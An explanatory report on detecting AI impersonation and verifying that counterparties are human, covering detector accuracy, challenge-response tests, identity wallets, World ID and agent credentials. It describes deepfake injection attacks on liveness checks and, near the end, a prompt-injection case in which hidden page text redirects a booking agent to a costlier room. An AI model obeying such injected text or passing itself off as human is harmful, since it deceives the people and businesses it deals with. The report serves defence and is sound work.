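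One generator, LTX 2.3, produced clips from the first frame of a real video. Participants called only 25.2% of these clips fake, nearly the same rate at which they called real clips fake.

Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, had 87 people judge clips of historical scenes, films and nature. Participants recognized 79% of the videos that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those generated from a text description. This reverses the order in Shykula and colleagues' study, where clips made from an image were generally harder to recognize. Evidently, a rule of thumb about which fakes are easier to spot doesn't carry over from one generator to another.

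*FakeParts* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. In it, 80 people judged clips that included partly altered videos and were right 75.3% of the time, better than every automated method in the comparison. They easily spotted obvious changes of style but had trouble with small insertions and deletions. All three studies used finished clips. On a live call, the software has much less time to produce each frame, but the viewer can't replay the video.

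### What automated detectors measure

Developers build most detectors by training a model on recordings, videos or messages that are known to be either human or machine-made. The model gives each new item a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more machines but also mistakenly flags more people.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance without fixing a threshold, usually with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. As a percentage, AUROC is 100 for a perfect detector and 50 for guessing. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many machines when its threshold is set to avoid flagging people. One detector in *FEND*, the study of an outbound calling agent, had an AUROC of about 95 but caught only 77% of the AI systems at a threshold that allowed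 it to flag 5% of people.

Müller and Choong ran a typical synthetic-speech detector alongside their listeners. One model, which had learned general patterns from a large amount of speech, converted each clip into a long series of numbers. A second model checked those numbers for traces of synthesis across pitch ranges and over time. The detector was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for people. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on voices from models that generate speech piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Such models now dominate freely available voice software.

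Software that scores how natural a voice sounds cannot tell a synthetic voice from a human one. Girard and colleagues tried three such programs, and all of them rated the human actors below every synthetic voice.

Some video detectors examine individual frames for odd textures or edges and average the scores. Others look at changes between frames, since a generated face may flicker or move unnaturally. Developers have trained many of these detectors on older face swaps, in which only part of the picture is artificial.

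A language model can calculate how likely each word in a text is, given the words before it. Text that consists largely of likely words probably came from a similar model, because models tend to choose such words and people are less predictable. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. Each pair contained one human and one machine. The commercial detector GPTZero picked the human 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% for human judges.

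That figure overstates how accurate the detector would be in most practical uses. A lender has one correspondent to assess, not a matched pair, and GPTZero's accuracy on single conversations was 77.4%. It also did poorly on ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, because ELIZA's canned phrases don't resemble a modern model's text. DetectGPT, an open-source program that also uses word probabilities, did no better than chance.

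Another approach is to have a language model judge the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human in 77.9% of pairs, but its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 59.0% when the machine had a persona, while GPTZero's did not fall. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an even weaker result: seven chatbots acting as judges identified three AI participants in 98 tests. A chatbot's opinion on whether an email came from a chatbot is easy to get but deserves little weight.

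**Behavior.** A detector can also use the timing of the other side's speech instead of its content. *FEND*'s timing detector uses the start and end times of each word in the other side's first turn, as transcription software reports them. People pause to think and breathe, while a synthetic voice usually leaves much shorter gaps. In writing, reply speed can be just as revealing. The AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, for example, replied faster than anyone could type. Timing is often easier to measure over a poor connection than fine details of sound, but an agent's owner can also change it more easily than the sound of a voice.

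### From the laboratory to a real call

Detectors lose much of their accuracy on material outside the collections their developers tested them on. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested well-known open-source detectors on videos, audio recordings and images that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. The table shows the AUROC of four of the detectors and how much they recovered after retraining on part of the new collection.

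| Detector | Material | On its original test data | On material from 2024 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 96 | 63 | 82 |
| AASIST | Voice | 100 | 43 | 91 |
| RawNet2 | Voice | 99 | 53 | 88 |
| P3 | Voice | 100 | 58 | 92 |

Commercial detectors did better. The best voice detector was right 89% of the time and caught 84% of the fakes, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of genuine recordings. The best video detector caught 77% of the fakes and wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of genuine videos. People had submitted this material because they were unsure about it, so an ordinary sample would probably be easier to classify. But the researchers had used commercial voice detectors to help label some of the recordings, which inflates the voice results.

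Detectors also perform worse on video from newer generators. Shykula and colleagues tested nine video detectors trained on older face swaps. The detector with the best score on an earlier benchmark, an AUROC of 94, scored 50 on the new clips, and the highest score among the nine was 70. Retraining the leading detector on clips from one recent generator raised its score to at least 93 on three commercial generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, but did not help with a fourth. Retraining it on clips from a different generator slightly lowered its average score. So detectors need regular retraining, and even their developers can't be sure in advance which new examples will help.

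Telephone lines make detection harder because they carry only a narrow band of sound, roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, which excludes some of the traces that voice detectors use. *FEND* tested five acoustic measurements. Four differed so much between two collections of human speech that they could not be evidence of synthesis. The fifth caught no AI when the researchers allowed no more than 1% of human speakers to be flagged. In calls from a single phone system, one measurement of high-pitched sound seemed to work well, but a control test suggested that it reflected the connection more than the speaker.

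If all the human examples in a detector's training data came from one type of phone line and all the synthetic examples from another, the detector may have learned only to tell the lines apart. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor how the detector performs on calls from the buyer's own phone system.

Accuracy also depends on the speaker's language and surroundings. Even after retraining, the voice detectors in Chandra and colleagues' study were about 7% less accurate on speech in languages other than English, 8% less accurate with background noise and 18% less accurate with music. Accents may also cause errors, because a detector trained on few Nigerian or Scottish speakers has little basis for judging what is normal for them. A company can check this by measuring the false-positive rate separately for each large group of its callers. Video quality often drops during ordinary calls, and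 *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which simple reductions in quality defeated most open-source detectors.

*FEND* offers the best evidence from real phone calls. The complete system combines the timing detector with others that recognize voicemail and phone menus, and it gives an answer within 20 seconds. In a test on 501 calls, it wrongly labeled seven of 241 live people (2.9%) as automated. It mistook only one of 35 AI systems for a human, but it mistook 18 for voicemail.

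These numbers are good, but the AI systems were call-screening assistants, apparently all from one product, and did not need to pass as human. An agent whose owner wanted it to do so would be a harder test. The timing measurement also needs at least four words, and only 62 of the 481 people in the full sample began with that many.

### Asking the caller to do something

Instead of only listening, the recipient can ask the caller for something that a person can do easily and a synthetic voice or face is likely to do badly. This is a challenge-response test. *DF-Captcha* (2022) outlined how one could work during a suspicious call:

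1. A recorded message asks the caller to perform a short task, which software has chosen to suit the type and quality of the call.
2. The software cuts out the few seconds in which the caller responds.
3. A detector looks for distortion in those seconds.
4. The recipient decides whether to continue, look more closely or ask for another task.

*Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) developed this into four checks on a caller's response to a requested task. The response has to sound real, come from the same voice as the rest of the call, contain the task and arrive in time. Without the second and third checks, a caller could pass by responding in a different voice or doing nothing. The researchers report that detectors were right 71% of the time on ordinary speech and 91% to 100% of the time on the responses, depending on the task.

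A system called GOTCHA tried eight tasks for video, and *PITCH* (2024) reports that they consistently and measurably reduced the quality of live deepfakes. *PITCH* itself tested 20 tasks for phone calls, such as sounding happy, with recordings from 100 people. On a difficult selection of the responses, people alone were right 72.6% of the time and the software alone 87.7%. When the software tagged suspicious calls and people made the final decision, they were right 84.5% of the time, though they overruled some correct tags.

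These results may not hold for current AI agents. The tests target a human who speaks live through software that imitates someone else's voice. They work because the software was built for ordinary speech but has to convert whatever sound the human makes. An AI agent generates its own speech and may fail at different tasks. The most capable voice converter in the *Deepfake CAPTCHA* experiments also dates from 2021. A task that exposed it may be easy for a current system, so anyone who relies on such tasks has to keep testing them against new software.

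These tests also burden honest callers. A treasurer in an open-plan office may not want to hum or sound delighted on request, and someone with a sore throat, a stammer or a hearing impairment may do it badly. Some customers will take offense and hang up. It makes sense to save the tests for calls that already look suspicious or would move a lot of money, and to offer another way to continue for anyone who can't or won't take part.

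### Why puzzles and trick questions have lost value

The familiar CAPTCHA asks a website visitor to read warped letters or find the traffic lights in a picture. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* contrasts these tests of interpretation with its own tasks, which require the machine to create something. The familiar tests worked because software was bad at interpreting images, but today's models do it well. Andrew Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs in 2023, and found that bots described in earlier research were mostly faster and more accurate than the people. A puzzle can still slow down cheap mass abuse, but passing one is no longer much evidence that a visitor is human.

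Trick questions also become outdated, because a riddle that defeats one model often fails against the next version, particularly once people have discussed it online. The expert networks that are writing questions to trip up AI avatars will therefore have to replace them often. Knowledge questions are unreliable because a model may know more than any applicant would. Judges in the Turing test tended to treat gaps in knowledge as a sign of a human, which helped the models with a persona. Asking a counterparty directly whether it is an AI is still easy, but the answer is useful mainly if it says yes.

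### Bots at the poker table

Real-money poker sites have looked for undisclosed software for about two decades, because a bot that plays well takes money from their other customers. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em.

A poker site has far more evidence than someone on a single call. It records every bet an account makes and how long each decision takes. It can also collect mouse movements, playing hours, and details of devices and internet connections. People slow down over difficult decisions, get tired, and often play worse after losing a large pot. A simple bot does none of this, and a more sophisticated one has to imitate it for thousands of hands. Often the best clue is several accounts playing alike, because copies of one program make the same choices. PokerStars has also asked players suspected of using bots to film themselves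 while playing.

Some poker sites publish counts of the bot accounts they close. In 2019 partypoker said it had closed 277 bot accounts since the previous December and returned more than $700,000 to players. Outsiders can't tell from such totals how many bots kept playing, or how many of the closed accounts belonged to humans who played unusually consistently.

Other players sometimes notice signs of a bot that the operator has missed. In 2015, PokerStars customers compared their records on a forum and found a group of accounts that played pot-limit Omaha with almost identical statistics. They estimated that these accounts had won about $1.5 million.

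Online poker sites have more trouble detecting a human who follows advice from a program on another device than a bot that plays on its own, because a real person owns the account and moves the mouse. The site can only look for decisions that match the program's recommendations more closely than an unaided person could manage. Establishing this takes many hands, and it may implicate a very good player who had no help.

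Expert networks could also look for machines by comparing accounts. One interview reveals little, but a network that keeps transcripts could notice if several applicants with different names and careers gave the same example in nearly the same words. A fund that hires one expert for an hour can't make this comparison.

### Real people who fail, and machine answers that pass

Even a perfect voice detector would establish only how the sound was made. It would also flag people who cannot speak, or whose speech is hard to understand, and who use a communication aid to read their words aloud, as Stephen Hawking did for the last three decades of his life. *When voices can be cloned*, a 2026 paper, cites research in which users of such aids judged AI-generated voices partly by whether they could recognize themselves in them. Labeling such a caller's voice as fake would be insulting and would wrongly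 suggest that the caller is not a person.

Live translation creates the same problem on a larger scale. A supplier in Osaka may speak Japanese while software speaks the English translation, perhaps in a copy of the supplier's voice. Both the sound and the timing then come from a machine, so a timing detector such as *FEND*'s would probably also wrongly flag the supplier as a machine.

| Who is on the line | What an accurate voice detector finds | Whose answers the listener hears |
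|---|---|---|
| A person using a communication aid | Synthetic voice | The person's |
| A person speaking through live translation | Synthetic voice | The person's, apart from translation errors |
| A person reading out a chatbot's replies | Human voice | The chatbot's |
| An AI agent with a synthetic voice | Synthetic voice | The agent's |

Older tools make cruder mistakes. Call centers have long used software to tell people from answering machines, and *FEND* tested a widely used open-source version, Asterisk. It labeled 65.8% of live people as machines with its standard settings, and 29.8% after extensive tuning. The program treats a short "Hello?" as a sign of a person and anything longer than a few words as a sign of a recording, so it mistakes someone who answers with a company name, a department and a greeting for a machine.

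Text detectors can discriminate against people who are not native English speakers. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of these essays to AI, but they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. People with smaller vocabularies choose more predictable words, and those detectors treated predictability as a sign of a machine. Detectors have improved since then, but a lender that screened emails this way could still turn away immigrants who run sound businesses. Many people also use software to polish their emails, which is no evidence of whether they mean what they send.

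The harm from a false positive depends on what happens to the person flagged. Answering one more question takes an honest applicant a minute, but an applicant whom a bank silently rejects may never learn why and so can't correct the mistake. The number of people wrongly flagged depends partly on the base rate. If nearly all callers are human, even a low false-positive rate can flag more people than machines.

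A voice detector has the opposite weakness when a human reads out a chatbot's replies, because it correctly identifies the voice as human but does not detect that a chatbot wrote the words. That may matter little on a loan call, but it defeats the purpose of a paid expert call. A text detector could examine the transcript, but Hager and colleagues tested typed chats, and transcribed speech may give different results.

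## Verifying that a counterparty is a real person

Detectors miss some machines and mistake some people for machines, so someone with a lot at stake may prefer to ask for evidence that the counterparty is a person. The available methods tie the counterparty to something an AI agent can't easily produce, such as a phone number the other side already knows, a passport, or physical presence at a meeting. They differ in what they establish, who learns it, and how long before the conversation the check takes place.

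### Calling back

Suppose a treasurer gets a call in the finance chief's voice, ordering a payment of $400,000 to a new supplier. An independent call-back has three steps:

1. The treasurer ends the call without agreeing to anything.
2. She finds the finance chief's number somewhere the caller could not have influenced, such as the company directory. For an outside firm, she could use a contract signed before the request arrived.
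3. She calls that number, repeats the amount and the receiving account, and asks whether the finance chief ordered the payment.

If whoever answers the known number says yes, the treasurer has that person's confirmation of this particular request just before she pays. She doesn't have to judge the voice, which helps because a good clone fools most listeners. In the Arup fraud, calling any of the deepfaked colleagues on their number in the company directory would probably have exposed the deception.

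Criminals sometimes take over a phone number by persuading the mobile company to move it to a new SIM card, so it is safer to also call an office line or a second person for a large payment. A call-back also doesn't prove that a human answered. If an AI assistant picks up, the treasurer should ask it to put the finance chief on the line.

### Asking an employer or colleague

An expert network has no phone number on file for an applicant it has never dealt with. It can ask the company where the applicant claims to have worked, which may confirm that someone of that name held the job between certain dates. But an impostor using a real engineer's name and work history would pass this check, because it doesn't establish that the applicant is the person who held the job.

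To check that the applicant is the engineer whose career they claim, the network could give a one-time code to a former colleague, who sends it to an address the engineer has used for years. An applicant who then reads out the code during the interview has shown that they can receive messages meant for the real engineer. Asking a current employer is riskier because experts may not want their employer to know they take paid calls.

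However, the applicant usually supplies the colleague's name and could name an accomplice or a second AI agent. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025), the US government's technical rules for checking identity, let people vouch for an applicant at the lower levels of assurance, but only if they first prove their own identity to at least the same level as the applicant. An expert network could copy this rule, or it could choose the colleague instead of letting the applicant do so.

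### Meeting in person

An AI agent can't be physically present, so an in-person meeting shows everyone there that a human is taking part for as long as it lasts. It doesn't establish the visitor's name unless someone also checks a document, and matching a stranger's face to a small photograph is surprisingly hard. NIST requires staff who do this to train on difficult cases, such as twins and relatives, and to have their ability reassessed every year.

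The highest of NIST's three levels of identity assurance requires a session at a physical site with a trained staff member, who collects at least one biometric characteristic, such as a fingerprint or face image. The staff member may take part by video if the organization running the check controls the site and the equipment. An ordinary video call is less reliable, largely because the applicant controls the camera.

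A trip to a branch is a small burden for someone borrowing $2 million, but for someone joining an hour-long expert call, it would often be a bigger burden than the call itself.

### Documents and liveness checks

Most remote checks use an identity document instead. A typical one runs as follows:

1. The applicant enters a name and other details and photographs a passport or driving license.
2. Software examines the document for signs of forgery and compares the details with official or otherwise reliable records.
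3. The applicant takes a selfie or a short video. Software compares the face with the photograph on the document and runs a liveness check, which tests whether the face comes from a person present now.

An identity-verification company often does all this and gives the bank or network the result. A pass means that, at registration, someone who looked like the holder of an apparently genuine document was in front of a camera.

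Some organizations have their own staff do the comparison. The University of North Carolina, according to its help page *Zoom Identity Verification*, asks users to show an identity document over Zoom or in person before staff will, for example, reset a password. It doesn't accept a phone call or chat for this. Video gives staff more to look at, but they may still miss a synthetic face.

A fraudster can attack the camera stage in two ways. In a presentation attack, they show the camera something fake, such as a mask, a printed photograph or a screen playing a deepfake. In an injection attack, they bypass the camera and feed a fake image or video into the software, for instance with a program that imitates a webcam. The international standard that vendors usually cite, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers only presentation attacks, so a system can pass its tests and still accept injected video.

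NIST sets limits on several kinds of error:

| Error | Highest rate NIST allows |
|---|---|
| A remote check accepts an impostor's presentation attack | Below 7% |
| Face-matching software matches two different people | 1 in 10,000 |
| Face-matching software fails to match the right person | 1 in 100 |
| Document software accepts a forged document | 10% |
| Document software rejects a genuine document | 10% |

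These limits look less strict if a fraudster can try repeatedly. If each presentation attack had a 7% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a mask that fails once will probably fail again, but a buyer should still ask how many attempts the system allows.

NIST lists precautions against injection attacks. The software must look for signs that the video comes from something other than a real camera, and must analyze every image for manipulation. The provider must test its detection software on known fakes and tell the organizations that rely on the provider how many the software missed. If a staff member attends by video, the process must include unpredictable requests, such as to move an object between the camera and the face. NIST acknowledges that these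 measures can't stop every attack, and that all kinds of remote identity check are somewhat vulnerable. Its guidelines are written for US federal agencies and their suppliers, so a private lender would normally follow them by choice or because a contract requires it.

### The US Treasury's warning

On November 13, 2024, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN (2024), warned that banks and other financial institutions had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had altered or generated the photographs on driving licenses and passports, and sometimes combined these images with stolen personal data. Some opened accounts this way and used them to receive and launder money from other frauds.

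According to the alert, institutions often detected the fakes when they reviewed account-opening documents a second time, so those fakes had passed the first check. The alert includes no estimate of how many were never found.

FinCEN recommended live audio or video checks, while noting that criminals can use tools that generate answers to live prompts. Using these tools may still reveal inconsistencies, so some criminals avoid the check by claiming repeated technical problems or asking to switch to another channel. Honest customers with poor connections also report problems and ask to switch, so this behavior is a reason to offer a branch appointment rather than refuse the account.

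Later publications describe the same problem internationally. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, examined current and possible future risks in *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*. Plenitude Consulting's summary, *FATF Releases AI and Deepfakes Horizon Scan* (2026), says criminals use deepfakes to get past customer checks, including biometric ones, and mix real and invented data to create identities for people who don't exist. These warnings establish that the attacks work at least sometimes, but they don't give the share of fake applicants who get through, which a lender would need to compare systems.

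In the United States, some attention has shifted to documents that software can verify without judging a picture. The trade news site CFOtech describes policy papers that favor digital driving licenses. It also describes a 2026 bill in Congress that would have the Treasury fund states to develop these licenses. The bill refers to NIST's guidelines, so the guidelines may become more important outside government.

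### Digital identity wallets

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds official credentials. A government checks who someone is and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a bank requests particular facts from the wallet, such as a name and date of birth, the holder sees the request and approves it with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan. The phone then sends the signed facts and proof that it holds the credential's secret key, and the bank checks both.

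The bank learns within seconds that the government issued this credential and that someone who could unlock the phone approved the request. Nobody has to decide whether a face looks real, so a better deepfake doesn't help an attacker at this stage. A deepfake could help earlier, if it fools whoever issues the credential. Someone else who has both the phone and the PIN, such as the holder's spouse or assistant, could also use the wallet.

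A 2024 European Union regulation requires every member state to offer such a wallet by late December 2026. Use is voluntary and free for individuals. Banks and many other large businesses that must use strong authentication have another year to start accepting it. Italy has had a national version since 2024, while Germany planned to launch its wallet in January 2027. For now, a company can't assume that a European counterparty has one, and in most cases it needs a second method anyway for counterparties elsewhere.

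The EU wallet lets holders reveal only some of their data, so a website can confirm that a customer is over 18 without learning the customer's name. Businesses must also accept a pseudonym unless the law requires them to identify the person. Lenders generally must identify borrowers, so they will see real names.

### Personhood credentials

Some services don't need to know their users' names. A forum for private investors, for example, may only want to stop one person, or one company with a thousand AI agents, from posing as a crowd of enthusiastic shareholders. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, designed not to reveal which person.

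The proposal has two main requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can trace a holder from one service to another through the credential, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. The issuer could be a government or a private organization, and it could rely on existing identity documents, an in-person visit or biometrics such as iris scans.

One way to build such a system works like this:

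1. The applicant's phone creates a secret key, *k*, and a matching public key.
2. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then adds the public key to a list. The secret key never leaves the phone.
3. When the holder joins a service, *s*, the phone calculates a pseudonym, *N* = *H*(*k*, *s*). *H* is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.
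4. The phone sends *N* with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that *N* comes from a secret key whose public key is on the list.

If someone tries to open a second account on the investor forum, their phone produces the same pseudonym *N*, and the forum can refuse the account. The same person has a different *N* on another site, so the two sites can't match their records by comparing pseudonyms. The forum learns that one enrolled person is behind the account, but not who that person is.

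Adler and colleagues based the proposal on two limits of AI systems: they can't pass for people offline, and they can't break modern cryptography. The first limit still seems secure, but the second needs regular review as AI systems get better at mathematics.

### World ID

World ID, the largest system of this kind, belongs to World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A person visits a device called an Orb, which photographs their face and irises. If the irises don't match anyone already enrolled, the person gets a World ID on their phone. World counted about 12 million people verified this way in May 2025 and roughly 17 million by the end of that year, against a goal of a billion. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up. In October 2026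 World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that people must still visit an Orb to prove they are human.

The system can now verify participants in Zoom meetings. Zoom (2026) announced the feature in April, and Torpey (2026) reports that it became available to Zoom's enterprise customers on October 18. The software compares the image from the Orb, a new selfie and a frame of the person's Zoom video. If all three match, everyone on the call sees a badge on that person's picture. The Next Web (2026) reports that the comparison runs on the participant's device, and World says that no personal data leaves the phone. A host can require the check before letting anyone in, or request it from a participant during the call.

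The badge alone doesn't confirm a person's name, because an Orb doesn't check names. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* notes that the Orb provides proof of being human and is not an identity provider, although Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, describes the badge as a sign that people are human and are who they claim to be. A badge can support a name only if someone trustworthy has connected the two, as an employer can when it enrolls its own staff. Otherwise, a stranger could enroll at an Orb, join a call under the name of a supplier's finance chief and display a genuine badge.

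That stranger would have to appear with their own face, though, because a deepfake of the finance chief wouldn't match the Orb's image. The badge therefore gives good protection to colleagues who know what the finance chief looks like, but much less to a lender meeting the finance chief for the first time.

World named Bain Capital, VanEck Funds and the crypto investor Pantera Capital among the product's first partners, and the financial firms will keep Orbs in their offices to enroll staff. This is weak evidence of demand in finance, because Pantera and Bain's crypto arm had already bought World's cryptocurrency, as Torpey notes, and World named no bank as a customer.

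### What regulators decided about the iris scans

The main legal problems are how much biometric data is collected and how consent is obtained. In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning because its collection of face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive". A year later Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, finding that it had obtained consent by offering people its cryptocurrency. The Philippines' privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025 after reaching a similar conclusion about consent. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* also lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Portugal and South Korea among the places where World faces a ban or other enforcement.

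The Hong Kong, Kenyan and Philippine decisions concern how World collected the data, not whether the Orb can tell people apart. A fund that scanned its employees' eyes without paying them in cryptocurrency would avoid the problem in Kenya and the Philippines, but European data protection authorities are generally skeptical of consent given to an employer because employees may not feel free to refuse. The fund would also have to explain why it needs iris scans when it already knows its staff and could call them back.

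### Objections to proving personhood

**Privacy.** World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, argues that users don't have to hand over their photographs and that anyone can inspect the project's open-source code. The images stay on the user's phone, but World has to keep a record derived from every user's irises to check whether a newcomer has already enrolled. It splits this record into encrypted fragments held by separate organizations. This is much better than storing photographs in a central folder, though users must trust those organizations not to combine the fragments. Keeping the record also conflicts with the right to have one's data deleted, because someone who could erase every trace could enroll again. In December 2024 the Bavarian data protection authority ordered World to provide deletion that complies with EU law.

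A system that relied on passports would avoid the iris scans but would have to record which passports it had already used. Any system that limits each person to one credential must keep some record.

Some real people can't complete these checks because they have no passport, modern phone or nearby Orb, or because an eye condition makes an iris scan impossible. Others may be wrongly flagged as duplicates. NIST allows identity services one false match per 1,000 searches, so a service that enrolled a million people at that rate would wrongly tell up to 1,000 of them that they were already registered. NIST therefore forbids rejecting anyone on this basis without a manual review. It also encourages providers to offer trained staff who can make exceptions for people without the usual documents. Fraudsters can exploit these exceptions, but without them real people would be denied accounts because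 they lack paperwork.

If many banks and websites required the same credential, its issuer could shut someone out of much of economic life by refusing or canceling it. Altman's position adds to this worry, because one of his companies sells tools that make convincing fakes and another sells proof that a user is a real person. Having several issuers would help, and the 2024 proposal allows for them, but it would weaken the limit on accounts per person. If a service accepts credentials from five issuers, one person might open five accounts. For most purposes that seems acceptable, since it would still prevent one person from opening thousands.

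Biometric Update reports that Matt Moynahan, chief executive of GetReal Security, told those asked to adopt World's system that it "deserves a hard look". His company sells deepfake detection, a competing approach, but his advice is sound for both products.

People can sell or lend their credentials, because the cryptographic check shows only that someone used an enrolled key, not that the enrolled person used it. In 2023 sellers in China offered World IDs for about $30 each. At that price, 1,000 credentials would cost $30,000, which is too much for someone posting advertisements but could be cheap for someone trying to move a share price. Issuers can respond by making credentials expire, or by asking for a matching selfie at each use, as World does for Zoom. A selfie stops a buyer who has only the key, but it does little to stop an owner who rents out the credential and takes the selfie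 for the renter.

### When a verified person lets an AI speak

All of these methods can miss a fraud in which the identity's real owner takes part. Suppose a former buyer of chip equipment registers with an expert network in March. She shows a genuine passport, passes the liveness check, and a former colleague confirms her career. In October a fund books an hour with her. She hasn't thought about the industry for months, so she reads out a chatbot's answers from a second screen, or leaves her camera off and lets an AI agent talk in a copy of her voice. In either case the fund pays for AI-generated answers, even though the network's checks all gave correct results.

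The gap between enrollment and participation varies a lot from one method to another:

| Method | When it last confirms something | What an AI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back | When someone at the known number approves the request | Have written or spoken the original request |
| Meeting in person | Throughout the meeting | Take over on later calls |
| Document and liveness check | At registration, perhaps months ago | Hold every later conversation |
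| Identity wallet | When the holder approves a request on the phone | Speak before and after the approval |
| World ID for Zoom | At the latest face match | Supply the words, or take over the account after the match |

Torpey reports that a single match on Zoom keeps the badge on the account for 24 hours by default, and that employers can extend this to 30 days. With the longest setting, a match on October 1 could cover an interview on October 30, and whoever had access to the account by then might appear under the badge. To reduce this risk, a host should request a new check at the start of the call and another before any decision.

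More frequent checks solve only part of the problem. Software could match the expert's face every second while she read an AI's answers aloud. A personhood credential has the same limit, though it does restrict the scale of the deception. The former buyer can let an AI speak for her, but she can't use her one credential to pose as fifty different experts.

In a payment or a loan, the other side can often check that a person made the decision, instead of checking who held the conversation. If the manufacturer's finance director personally signs the final loan terms with an identity wallet, or confirms them in a call-back, the lender has what it needs, even if an AI agent negotiated every clause. A fund can't do this on an expert call, because it is paying for the conversation itself. It could have the expert promise in writing not to use AI, which at least makes reading out a chatbot's answers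 a breach of contract. For an important investment, it could also hold the first interview in person, with phones and laptops out of reach, and compare the expert's later answers by video with those given in person.

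## Verifying AI agents and the people they act for

A lender can negotiate with a borrower's AI agent if the borrower's finance director personally signs the final terms. Until then, however, the lender is sending draft contracts and questions about the accounts to a supposed agent of the borrower that anyone could have set up. An agent credential, a signed digital statement of which AI agent is acting, for whom and with what authority, is meant to solve this problem. Unlike a personhood credential, which helps a service keep software out, it lets the service admit software whose origin it can check.

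### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the finance director of Dunmore Castings, the invented manufacturer from the chat example, wants an AI agent to renew the company's subscription to a metals price service. The steps below combine parts of several schemes:

1. The finance director approves a mandate, or limited permission, on her phone. The agent may spend up to $1,200 with this supplier, once, before Friday. Her phone signs the mandate with a secret key.
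2. The card network gives the agent a payment token to use instead of the card number. The token works only for this agent, so a thief who copies it can't easily spend with it elsewhere.
3. The agent visits the supplier's website and signs its request with a key belonging to the company that runs the agent.
4. The supplier finds the matching public key and checks the signature. It may also check whether the agent is on a registry of approved agents.
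5. The supplier returns a signed offer of twelve months of data for $1,150.
6. Ordinary software compares the offer with the mandate. If the offer fits, the agent accepts it.
7. The bank checks the token and the mandate and makes the payment. Each party keeps copies of the signed records.

A digital signature is a number calculated from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has changed the message.

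The records help in a dispute. If the supplier charges $1,500, the signed offer shows that it agreed to $1,150. If the finance director denies ordering anything, the mandate is good evidence that someone who could unlock her phone approved the purchase. But if she wanted copper prices and got steel prices, the record may not help, because the mandate she signed can be vaguer than what she meant. Contract law would usually hold Dunmore to the purchase anyway.

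A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent is still following its user's instructions. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains how a website can hijack an agent through prompt injection. The model receives its user's request and the text of a web page as a single stream, so a hotel could hide a sentence in its page saying that the user now wants a big suite instead of the cheapest room. A hijacked agent would sign that booking with its genuine key. A price limit in the mandate would prevent the suite booking if ordinary software enforces the limit and the model can't override it, but it wouldn't stop the agent from booking a worse room at a permitted price.

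### What a signed web request proves

Websites have traditionally recognized programs by their network address or by the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser or bot. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that anyone can copy a user-agent string, and that agents often run on rented cloud machines whose network addresses don't clearly show who is using them. Agreeing on a password with each website would be impractical for an agent that visits more than a few.

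A draft from the Web Bot Auth group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, describes how websites can verify agents. Each request an agent sends carries a signature, an expiry time and the web address where the agent's operator publishes its public keys. The website fetches the keys from that address and checks the signature. Because the address stays the same, the website can recognize the agent next time even if the operator has changed the keys.

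According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether it has authority for the request. The protocol doesn't identify the user either. A fraudster could register a domain name resembling that of Harrow Lane Credit, publish keys there and sign every request correctly, so the recipient still has to know which domain belongs to the lender.

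The minimum signature is also too weak for a payment. It may cover only the website's name, in which case someone who sees one signed request can reuse the signature on a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours, which is a long time for a payment. An agent can also sign the exact page and a digest of the message's contents, which would protect the quantity and price in an order, and a merchant should require both.

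Someone who reviews a website's checks should confirm that the site stores each key with the address that published it. If the site stores only the keys, an impostor can give a well-known agent's address and sign with a key the site learned from somewhere else. The logs would then show the impostor as the well-known agent, and the real operator would have no way to notice.

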